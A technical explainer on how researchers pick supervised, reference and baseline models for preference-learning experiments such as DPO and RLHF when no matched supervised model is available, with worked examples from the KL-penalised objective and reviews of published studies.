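# Choosing baseline models for preference-learning experiments when no matched supervised model exists

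## What a matched supervised model is and what it is needed for

Preference learning trains language models on judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. To find out what preference learning achieves, researchers compare the preference-trained model with a matched supervised model. The matched model started from the same base model, learned the same task from examples, and differs only in that its training stopped before preference learning.

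Developers often don't release that intermediate model, and for many combinations of base model and dataset nobody has trained one. Researchers then train a substitute or use a finished assistant model instead. How much the substitution matters depends on what the supervised model was for, and in the usual design it has several uses.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

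Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the data. The model trains on prompts paired with good responses, written by people or stronger models, and training raises the probability of those responses. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills, but the data contains only examples to imitate, with no responses marked as bad.

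Preference training supplies the missing negative signal. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. In early work people made these judgments, but according to Lambert, a strong language model makes them in most of today's popular open datasets. Researchers can use the pairs to train a reward model, a language model adapted to give each response a single score, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the trained model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

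A reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. The number β sets the penalty's weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that pursues the same penalised goal without a separate reward model. DPO trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's.

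### Four jobs for one model

In the standard pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, researchers sample two answers to each prompt from the SFT model and ask labellers to compare them. They start preference training from the same model's weights and use a frozen copy of it as the reference model. They usually also use the SFT model as the baseline when they report results.

The supervised model affects the trained model when it writes responses, provides the starting point or serves as the anchor, so a poor starting model leads to a different trained model. When it serves as the baseline, it affects only the number in the results table, but a poor baseline can make a good model look like a larger advance than it is.

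The jobs also depend on one another. The KL penalty protects against bad reward scores by keeping the trained model close to the text the labellers judged. This works if the reference model, or a very similar model, wrote that text. If the pairs came from unrelated sources, the penalty still keeps the trained model close to the reference, but the reference may be far from anything the labellers saw.

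A substitute may fill only some of these roles. When the SFT model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a new model on the preferred response of each pair. This model can serve as the starting point, the reference and the baseline, but it did not generate the pairs. A released instruct model (a finished assistant that has often already had preference training) can also serve as the starting point and the reference, and it can generate new pairs if the researchers collect new preference labels. Using it as the baseline changes what the experiment measures, because its score already reflects whatever training its makers gave it.

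Researchers disagree about how much it matters which model wrote the responses. Lambert reports that the work around Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, favoured on-policy data, in which the model being trained writes some of the responses. Two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs in which one outside model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller outside model wrote every rejected one. The theory was that the contrast within a pair matters more than which models wrote it. If so, a substitute model loses little by having written none of the pairs.

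### Two early matched designs

Two OpenAI projects are often treated as the textbook cases, but neither used one supervised model for all four jobs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

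| Job | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the compared responses | Mostly earlier supervised models; also the final one, reinforcement-learning models and people | Mostly supervised models, some reinforcement-learning models |
| Starting model | The final supervised model | GPT-3 after 2 passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in |
| Reference model | The same model | The same model as the start |
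| Comparison baseline | The same model, at each size | A separate SFT model, after 16 passes over the demonstrations |

The summarisation study comes closest to a full match. Its final supervised model was the starting point and anchor for the reinforcement learning, and also the baseline. The summaries used for the preference data came from more varied sources. Over half of the 64,832 comparisons set a summary from one of the project's first two supervised models against a human-written summary or another by the same model. For the headline result, labellers compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. They preferred those of the preference-trained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The size difference breaks the match, but it favours the supervised model and so biases the comparison against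 the study's claim.

Ouyang and colleagues used two SFT models. They started reinforcement learning from one that was lightly trained with added pretraining text, because that text helped the reinforcement learning stage. For the comparison, they used a model trained for 16 passes, which they had picked by reward-model score after a search over learning rates and training lengths. This gives SFT a fair chance, but the two models being compared differ in more than preference training, so the gap between them does not isolate its effect.

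The size of the result depended heavily on the baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the SFT model in about 73%. A reader who saw only the first figure would think preference training had produced some of the improvement that came from training on demonstrations.

Later pipelines make a match harder to find. According to Lambert, several developers now train a set of specialists (sometimes more than ten) from one shared SFT model, using further SFT and reinforcement learning. They then distil the specialists into a final model, so no single supervised model comes one training stage before it.

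### What a fair comparison holds constant

A comparison is matched when the two models have the same base model, earlier training, data, tuning effort and evaluation, and differ only in the factor being tested.

The base model comes first because it limits what later training can achieve. Lambert calls the choice among DPO-like algorithms "far less important than the initial model and the data used", which implies that a test of two algorithms on two different base models is mostly a test of the base models. Post-training done before the experiment can matter as much. When the Allen Institute for AI reissued its small model OLMoE Instruct with new post-training and largely the same pretraining, its average over popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. Two instruct models that share a base model can therefore be very unequal starting points.

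Equal data is hard to define because a preference-trained model has seen everything the SFT model saw, plus the preference pairs. If it performs better, the cause may be the preferences or the extra text and training. One control, Preferred-FT, fine-tunes the SFT model further on the preferred responses alone, so that it sees the same preferred text as the preference-trained model without learning which responses were rejected. Stiennon and colleagues raised a stricter standard, equal labour. They wrote that a fair comparison with supervised methods would have spent a similar amount of labeller time on writing high-quality demonstrations, but they judged this too expensive and did not run it.

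*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) tunes its preference methods in a common way. They share a batch size and a single pass over the data, and each gets its own search over the same four learning rates. For the SFT stage, the paper lists one learning rate. One is enough when every method starts from the resulting model and the methods are compared only with each other. It gives weaker support to a claim that they all beat SFT, because nobody searched for the best SFT model.

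The evaluation must use the same prompts, the same judge and comparable sampling settings for both models, because even small differences matter. Lambert cites a finding from the Olmo 3 project that scores on most evaluations of this kind have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up stays fixed, and adds that changing the prompt or sampling settings can move scores further.

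### Two questions that need different controls

Papers on preference training tend to ask two things at once: whether preference training helps at all, and whether method A beats method B.

To measure whether preference training helps, one needs the same model as it was just before that training, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT can produce much of the improvement by itself. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), SFT alone often brought meaningful gains on preference measures, especially in larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and DPO without prior SFT often failed to outperform it. A study that compared DPO only with the base model would not show whether SFT alone could have done as well. An instruct model cannot replace the missing SFT model either. If further preference training improves the instruct model, the result shows only the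 effect of adding to the preference training its developer already did, and if it does not, that earlier training may already have achieved the available gain.

Ranking method A against method B does not require a matched supervised model. Both methods must start from the same weights, train on the same pairs and receive the same tuning effort, but the starting model can have any training history because both methods inherit it. The ranking may not hold for a different starting model, which might suit B better.

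*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) separates the two questions. It proposes an addition to DPO-like algorithms and uses the same algorithms without the addition as baselines. It includes SFT models separately, to show how much all the methods improve on their starting point.

Current papers often run every method in two settings. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls them Base and Instruct. In the Base setting, the researchers first fine-tune a raw pretrained model on a public set of conversations, so preference training starts from an SFT model despite the setting's name. In the Instruct setting, they skip that step and start from an official instruct model. Only the Base setting includes a supervised model whose training the researchers know in full, so only that setting bears directly on whether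 preference training helps.

### How AlpacaEval 2 measures a win

Many of these experiments report their results as win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of open-ended answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, and 50% means the tested model matches the opponent. Two methods in the same table are therefore compared only indirectly, through their separate results against GPT-4 Turbo.

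The judge favours long answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked the opponent model itself to be concise, its raw win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For tested model *m*, opponent *b* and instruction *x*, the predicted chance of a win is

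$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how far length sways the verdict; the tanh function flattens the effect of very large differences. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the opponent than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction after the length term has gone to zero, an estimate of how the model would fare if its answers were as long as the opponent's.

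This correction narrowed the swing from concise to verbose to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction matters for supervised baselines because preference training tends to lengthen answers. The models that fell furthest in rank under the new measure were open models that had gone through preference training. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same problem with human judges. In their larger models, length accounted for about a third of the gap between preference training and SFT.

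The starting models in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* differ widely in win rate. The SFT models in its Base setup win 4% to 6% of comparisons, raw or length-controlled, and the instruct models in its Instruct setup win 27% to 53%. The results table labels both groups "SFT", so readers have to check which kind of model a gain starts from.

Length control does not fix other weaknesses. The instructions are fairly simple and in English, and judges of this kind tend to favour their own output, although the ranking of five models stayed much the same when Dubois and colleagues tried other judges. If each verdict counts as a win or a loss, sampling alone gives a model that wins a fifth of 805 comparisons a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and variation between training runs adds to that, so a one-point lead from a single run is weak evidence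 that one method is better than another.

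## What the training objective predicts when the starting model changes

Supervised and instruct starting models can differ by tens of points in win rate before an experiment begins. The KL-penalised objective gives a first indication of how that difference affects the result, because its exact solution contains the reference model as a factor.

### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO both aim for the model π that maximises

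$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the collection 𝒟, *y* is a response, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* when given *x*. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) scores how good the response is, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and the model's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the trained model and the reference model π_ref are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

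The solution, from which Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of a response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z(*x*). Z(*x*) is the sum of the multiplied values over all possible responses, so the new probabilities add up to one.

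Nobody can compute Z(*x*) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward, which gives β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(*x*). It then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another is σ(reward difference), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(*x*) cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models:

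$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The preferred response is *y_w*, the rejected one is *y_l*, and θ denotes the weights being trained. The average is now over the preference pairs, and *h*_θ(*y*) is the trained model's log-probability for a response *y* minus the reference model's.

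These formulas contain the reference model but not the weights from which training begins. Two runs with the same reference and the same pairs would therefore produce the same model if trained to the optimum, whatever weights they started from. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique when both the reference and the source of the pairs give every response some probability. In practice, training stops after one or a few passes, and the reference is usually a copy of the starting model, so changing the starting model also changes the reference.

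### Why raw gains from different starts are not comparable

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the better one's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The solution then multiplies any reference model's odds of giving the better response by e, about 2.72.

| Probability of the better response in the reference model | After training to the optimum | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 |
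| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |

Preference training raises the odds of a reference at 50% from 1 to 1 to 2.72 to 1. Training of equal strength on the same data raises the odds of a reference at 90% from 9 to 1 to 24.5 to 1. The log-odds rise by exactly 1 in both cases, but the first gain is 23.1 percentage points and the second is 6.1. Raw gains from different starting models are therefore not comparable.

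A very weak baseline can also make preference training look less effective than it would from a good supervised model, because the gain is largest for a reference near 38% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Benchmark win rates average over many prompts and possible responses, so the exact rule about log-odds does not apply to them. Gains still shrink near 0% and 100%, however, which matters when one study starts from a model that wins 5% of comparisons and another from a model that wins 40%.

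With a lighter penalty of β = 0.1, the same reward difference multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so references at 50% and 90% both end above 99.99%. The two trained models are almost the same, but their gains, about 50 and 10 points, are further apart than before. In theory, a small β removes most of the difference between starting models. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so how much β matters in practice has to be measured by experiment.

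### What a second round of preference training measures

The same solution shows what happens when the starting point is an instruct model with preference training behind it. Call the developer's supervised model π₀, the reward in the developer's training *r*₁ and its penalty weight β₁. If a researcher takes the resulting instruct model as both start and reference, and trains it on a new reward *r*₂ with weight β₂, applying the solution twice gives

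$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The old and new rewards add in the exponent. The experiment, which compares π₂ with the instruct model, measures only the second dose.

In the two-response example, if each round has a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the probability of the better response rises from 50% in the supervised model to 73.1% in the instruct model and 88.1% after the researcher's own training. The researcher reports a gain of 15.0 points. A matched comparison would have shown a gain of 23.1 points for one round of the same training, or 38.1 points for both rounds together. If the new pairs favor behavior that the developer's training discouraged, the two rewards partly cancel, and the second round may look weak because it is undoing the first.

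For the chat experiment in *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had some preference training. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%. This 2.4-point gain is the effect of additional preference training, and updating only the last four layers of the network may have reduced it further.

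The sum of rewards is an idealisation that assumes both rounds reached their optimum and the developer's method followed the penalised objective. The formula can be kept without these assumptions by defining *r*₁ as β₁ log(π₁/π₀), where π₁ is the instruct model. Almost any released model fits that definition, but *r*₁ then includes the effects of everything the developer did between the two checkpoints, such as further supervised training, safety training and any averaging of weights. A researcher would also need the missing model, π₀, to calculate *r*₁.

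### When another model wrote the pairs

A substitute reference model usually differs from the model that generated the preference data. UltraFeedback, the public dataset used in many of these experiments, contains responses from several models, including GPT-4, so no single reference model can match its source.

The derivation of DPO does not depend on the source of the response pairs. Suppose the source gives every response nonzero probability, the data is unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the trained model can represent any set of probabilities. Then the source affects only how often each pair appears, and the loss has its minimum at the optimal model, π*. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), the last assumption can be relaxed so that the network only has to be able to represent π*.

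Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and this can break the result even with unlimited data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO raises the number because A is better than C. With β = 1, this cuts the probability of the best response, B, from 33% to about 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. If most pairs had compared B with A or C, DPO would have lowered the number, making B more likely. The example is tiny and its imbalance extreme, but it shows that the mix of pairs can affect the answer,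 so the writer of the responses matters even with unlimited data.

With finite data, the larger worry is responses missing from the pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a step of DPO training leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the source of the pairs could never have produced it. This can hold strictly only if training adjusts each response separately. In a network, responses share weights, so training on some also changes the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues give a benign example, in which a middling response shares features with both the best and the worst one. Training only on pairs of the middling and worst responses raises the probability of the best one, while the middling response becomes less likely even though the pairs prefer it. Such extrapolation is not guaranteed to favor better responses.

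### Coverage

Coverage theory, from research on reinforcement learning, makes the worry precise. A dataset has global coverage with constant C if, for every model π that training might produce, π(*y*|*x*) is never more than C times the writer's probability of the same response. Since π could in principle put all its probability on any one response, the writer must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.

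Song and colleagues analyse the case in which the reference model generated the pairs. They prove that DPO falls short of the best achievable value of the penalised objective by at most the order of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied rewards on responses like those in the data. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs only local coverage, meaning the ratio stays small for models within a limited KL distance of the reference. The local coverage constant is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

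The reason is where each method applies the penalty. Suppose there are three responses, and the reference model can write only the first two. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between their probabilities, so scaling both down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The lost probability goes to the third response, which appears in no pair. If the implied reward of both known responses is too low by 0.1, about 10% of the probability moves to the third response when β = 1, and about 63% when β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning would penalize this infinitely, because the trained model would write the third response during training. A real language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so C is finite, but a response with a one-in-a-million chance is enough to make C a million.

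In experiments by Song and colleagues, plain DPO drifted further from its reference model than its derivation suggests. To reduce the drift, they kept the DPO loss and added a KL penalty computed on text that the model generates during training. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a supervised model of 2.8 billion parameters as the start, the penalty raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL distance from 69 to 49, averaged over three training runs.

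When the writer and the reference differ, the writer's coverage is what matters. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method that learns from a fixed set of pairs needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of C/ε² pairs to bring the error below ε, where C measures how well the writer covers the target model alone. Borrowed data can therefore help or hurt. A strong writer may produce good responses that a weak reference model almost never would. But the target is the reference model reweighted by reward, so a writer with a very different style may rarely produce the text that the target model would write.

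Several repairs to DPO need only the target to be covered, but they lose their guarantees when the writer's probabilities are unknown. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair that does not need those probabilities. The method splits the pairs into separate parts, trains a DPO-style model on each, and gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so that one model's mistake cannot raise a response's probability. The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, where training can adjust each response to each prompt separately.

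They also trained language models on UltraFeedback and compared each with its own starting model on AlpacaEval 2. With a Llama model, their method won 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier fixes. With a Mistral model, it won 87.2%, against 82.8% and 72.4%. Under plain DPO, the win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell markedly. These results are consistent with the mismatch explanation but don't isolate the mismatch as the cause. That would require training the same language models on pairs written by the reference model, a comparison the team made only in a small synthetic problem.

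### What Preferred-FT and on-policy data correct

Rafailov and colleagues recommend Preferred-FT as a substitute for a matched supervised model because it moves the reference model towards the data. A reference model trained on the preferred text gives such text a reasonable probability, so the penalty keeps the trained model near responses that labellers have judged.

However, the new reference imitates the preferred responses rather than the model that wrote both responses. Song and colleagues call it more realistic to assume that the reference matches the source of both responses than that it matches the preferred ones alone. In the two-response example, suppose the missing supervised model writes each response half the time and every pair contrasts the two. Labellers pick the better response in 73.1% of pairs, so a perfect Preferred-FT model writes it 73.1% of the time. DPO with β = 1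 then raises this to 88.1%, a gain of 15.0 points over the Preferred-FT baseline, whereas DPO from the missing model would have gained 23.1 points. Preferred-FT has already learned from the preferences once, much as an instruct model has. As a baseline, it therefore tends to understate what preference training adds to ordinary supervised training, although it gives a stricter test of whether the rejected responses contribute anything.

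In some designs, the rejected responses in theory contribute nothing. Pan and colleagues show that if the rejected responses come from the reference model, the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws, and β = 1, then DPO's optimum is exactly the distribution of the preferred responses, which is also Preferred-FT's target. Their experiments point in a similar direction, since better preferred responses consistently improved DPO and changes in the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Moving the reference with Preferred-FT also doesn't add good responses that are missing from the pairs.

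On-policy data removes the mismatch by changing the data instead of the reference model, since the reference model generates the first round of responses itself. Kim and colleagues also argue that each round moves the model closer to the target, so its next batch contains more of the responses that matter and the next update is more accurate. In their setting, the number of pairs needed to reach an error of ε grows with C ln(1/ε) instead of C/ε². Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 requires about 4.6C pairs instead of 10,000C.

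The proof requires labels that follow the true preferences and batches large enough to overcome the first model's poor coverage. If the starting model almost never writes a good answer, the first batches will seldom contain one, and this problem is worst with a weak substitute. In practice the labels usually come from a reward model or another language model, and Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on signals from the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting. Pan and colleagues also cite work in which heavy use of on-policy data made training unstable. Even with on-policy pairs, an experiment that starts from an instruct model measures the effect of a second round of preference training.

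### When the reference model favours the rejected response

The KL-penalised solution also predicts trouble on single pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* studies pairs to which the reference model gives the wrong order. Define a model's margin on a pair as the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and write Δ_θ for the margin of the model in training and Δ_ref for that of the reference. DPO multiplies the pull of each pair by the weight

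$$\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

which shrinks as the trained model improves on the reference. Take β = 1 and a reference margin of −3, so that the rejected response is about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. Once training has brought the margin to −1, the weight is down to 0.12, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. A loss without a reference model would give the pair a weight of 0.73. The paper's name for this early fading is premature satisfaction.

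*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) had already found the predicted pattern in three models trained with DPO, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Before overfitting, training corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. Most of the drop in loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

With a reference margin of −3, a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the exact solution has a margin of −2, so it still gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. A model at −1 has already gone past that solution. The penalty is designed to keep the model close to the reference, and whether this is a fault depends on how far the reference can be trusted. Staying close is reasonable if the reference generated the pairs and the reward estimates are noisy. It is harder to defend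 when the reference is a substitute, which may give the preferred response a low probability only because another model generated it in an unfamiliar style.

Choosing a better reference helps only partly. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs had a negative reference margin even when the reference was a Llama-3-8B model already trained on preferences with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model. These margins use each response's total log-probability, with no correction for length. Since longer texts have lower total probability, some of those pairs may have negative margins only because the preferred answer is longer.

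The proposed correction replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). Where the reference has the right order, nothing changes. Where it has the wrong order, training treats it as neutral and keeps pushing until the preferred response is the more likely one. The paper calls the method HyPO, a name that Song and colleagues had already given to their different remedy. The results for Llama-3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning on public conversations, separate the correction from the other changes in the full recipe:

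| Training | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% |
| DPO plus a supervised loss on the preferred response | 26.1% |
| DPO with the clipped reference margin | 28.8% |
| The same, plus a fixed extra margin | 29.3% |
| Clipped margin, plus a SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% |
| All three changes | 34.7% |

The fair test compares clipping alone with DPO, using the same supervised starting model, reference model, data and settings. The clipped version won 55.9% of direct comparisons on 805 prompts, more than sampling noise would explain, and the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. These results support the diagnosis, but each method was trained only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

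The full method produced the headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across models and benchmarks. For this model, clipping accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points, and most of the rest depends on the SimPO-trained reference, which the DPO baseline did not have. Because successive rewards add, the optimum with such a reference includes the effect of its earlier preference training, even though the starting weights are those of a supervised model. Clipping can also do harm when the reference ranks two responses correctly and the labeller does not. DPO's weight on the pair fades, which limits the damage, but the clipped loss keeps pushing the model towards the worse response.

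## What published experiments use as a substitute, and why

The penalised objective can be used with any reference model, but researchers mostly have to use what is public. This usually includes preference pairs, pretrained weights and perhaps a finished instruct model, but seldom the supervised model that generated the pairs. Researchers report what they used instead and, more briefly, why.

### Three tasks in the DPO paper

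Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and tested it on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue. The supervised model matched the preference data closely for the reviews and roughly for the summaries. No such model existed for the dialogue, so they had to make one.

For the film reviews, the team controlled every step. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an early OpenAI model, on reviews from the site IMDb, and the resulting SFT model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 short openings. Each set of four makes six pairs, which gave 150,000 preference pairs in total. A sentiment classifier marked the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred. The same SFT model was also the starting model and the reference, as in the standard pipeline.

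Since the classifier defined the true reward, the team could plot each method's reward against its KL divergence from the SFT model. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in this field) even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. The match is close to ideal, but the task only involves getting a small model to write cheerful text.

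For the Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues started from a public version of the six-billion-parameter GPT-J that CarperAI had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The preference pairs came from an earlier study by Stiennon and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues describe the source of the pairs as a different but similarly trained SFT model, which is a simplification because the collection was mixed and also included human-written summaries. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same GPT-J weights, so the comparison between them is matched even though that model wrote none of the pairs.

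GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model, so on this task DPO's advantage did not come merely from training on more good summaries.

The team also compared the SFT model directly with PPO. People preferred the SFT model's summary 43% of the time, while GPT-4, with the prompt used for the main results, chose it only 32% of the time. The measured advantage of preference training over its supervised starting point was therefore much larger with GPT-4 as the judge than with people.

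For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, about 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses and a human preference. The responses came from an unknown large language model, and no standard SFT model existed for the task, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly released base model, on only the preferred responses and started DPO from the result. GPT-4 then compared each method's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset's test portion.

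For reviews and summaries, Preferred-FT continues from an existing SFT model and serves as a control for the extra text. For dialogue, it starts from the base model and replaces the missing SFT model, so the experiment has no separate control. In the dialogue task, DPO's lead over Preferred-FT may come from the rejected responses, or partly from further training on preferred responses the model had already seen. A second Preferred-FT model, trained for as long as both stages together, would separate the two explanations. The Reddit result suggests that the extra training adds little, but it comes from a different dataset and model.

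### A missing PPO model

The dialogue experiment also lacked a PPO model with the same starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public six-billion-parameter model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, instead of training their own. They found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B, although successful preference training should have put the larger model well ahead. Its training may have failed, or it may have needed a prompt format that the team did not find. Either way, the result applies only to that model and is not evidence about PPO as a method.

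The team then used best-of-128 sampling as a "rough proxy" for PPO. The Preferred-FT model writes 128 responses to a prompt, and a reward model trained on the preference pairs picks the one it scores highest. They justified the substitute by citing their Reddit results and arguing that both methods optimize the same reward. In this comparison, DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better. Among the methods that don't need heavy computation to produce an answer, only DPO improved on the dataset's preferred responses.

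The advantage of best-of-128 over the public PPO model is that it samples from Preferred-FT, the same fine-tuned Pythia model that DPO started from, so a weaker starting point cannot explain its score. But it never changes the model's weights, which limits how far its output distribution can move from Preferred-FT. It can return a response only if the model draws it at least once in 128 attempts, so a response's probability can rise at most 128-fold. The KL divergence from Preferred-FT is then at most ln 128, or about 4.9. In the film-review task, PPO's divergence targets ranged from 3 to 12. A real PPO run on the dialogues could have moved further than best-of-128, and either gained more reward or exploited errors in the reward model.

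The dialogue comparison can therefore show that DPO improved on a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses and matched a compute-intensive search through that model's answers, but it cannot rank DPO against PPO. The evidence for that ranking comes from the review and summarization experiments, where both methods started from the same weights.

### The Base and Instruct setups

By 2024, researchers had proposed many variants of DPO and tested them from different starting points. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared their own method with eight others under common conditions. Their loss replaces DPO's comparison with a reference model by the average log-probability per token:

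$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w)-a_\theta(y_l)]-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a_\theta(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response, *a*_θ(*y*) is the average log-probability, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. The number β only scales the scores, since the loss contains no KL penalty. The formula has no reference model, so the starting model affects SimPO only through the initial weights.

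The team ran every method on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in both the Base and the Instruct setup. In the Base setup, they trained each base model for one pass over UltraChat-200k, a public collection of conversations, and then applied preference training on UltraFeedback. They valued this setup for its "high level of transparency", because anyone can inspect the data behind the supervised model. However, the supervised stage is not Preferred-FT, because it trains on UltraChat conversations, while the preference pairs come from other models' answers to other prompts.

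In the Instruct setup, Meng and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 because extensive instruction training had made these models more powerful and robust. But they say in the main text that the models' makers had not disclosed their preference training, and in a footnote that it was unclear whether the models had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone or the complete pipeline. They nevertheless call them SFT models "for simplicity", including in the results table.

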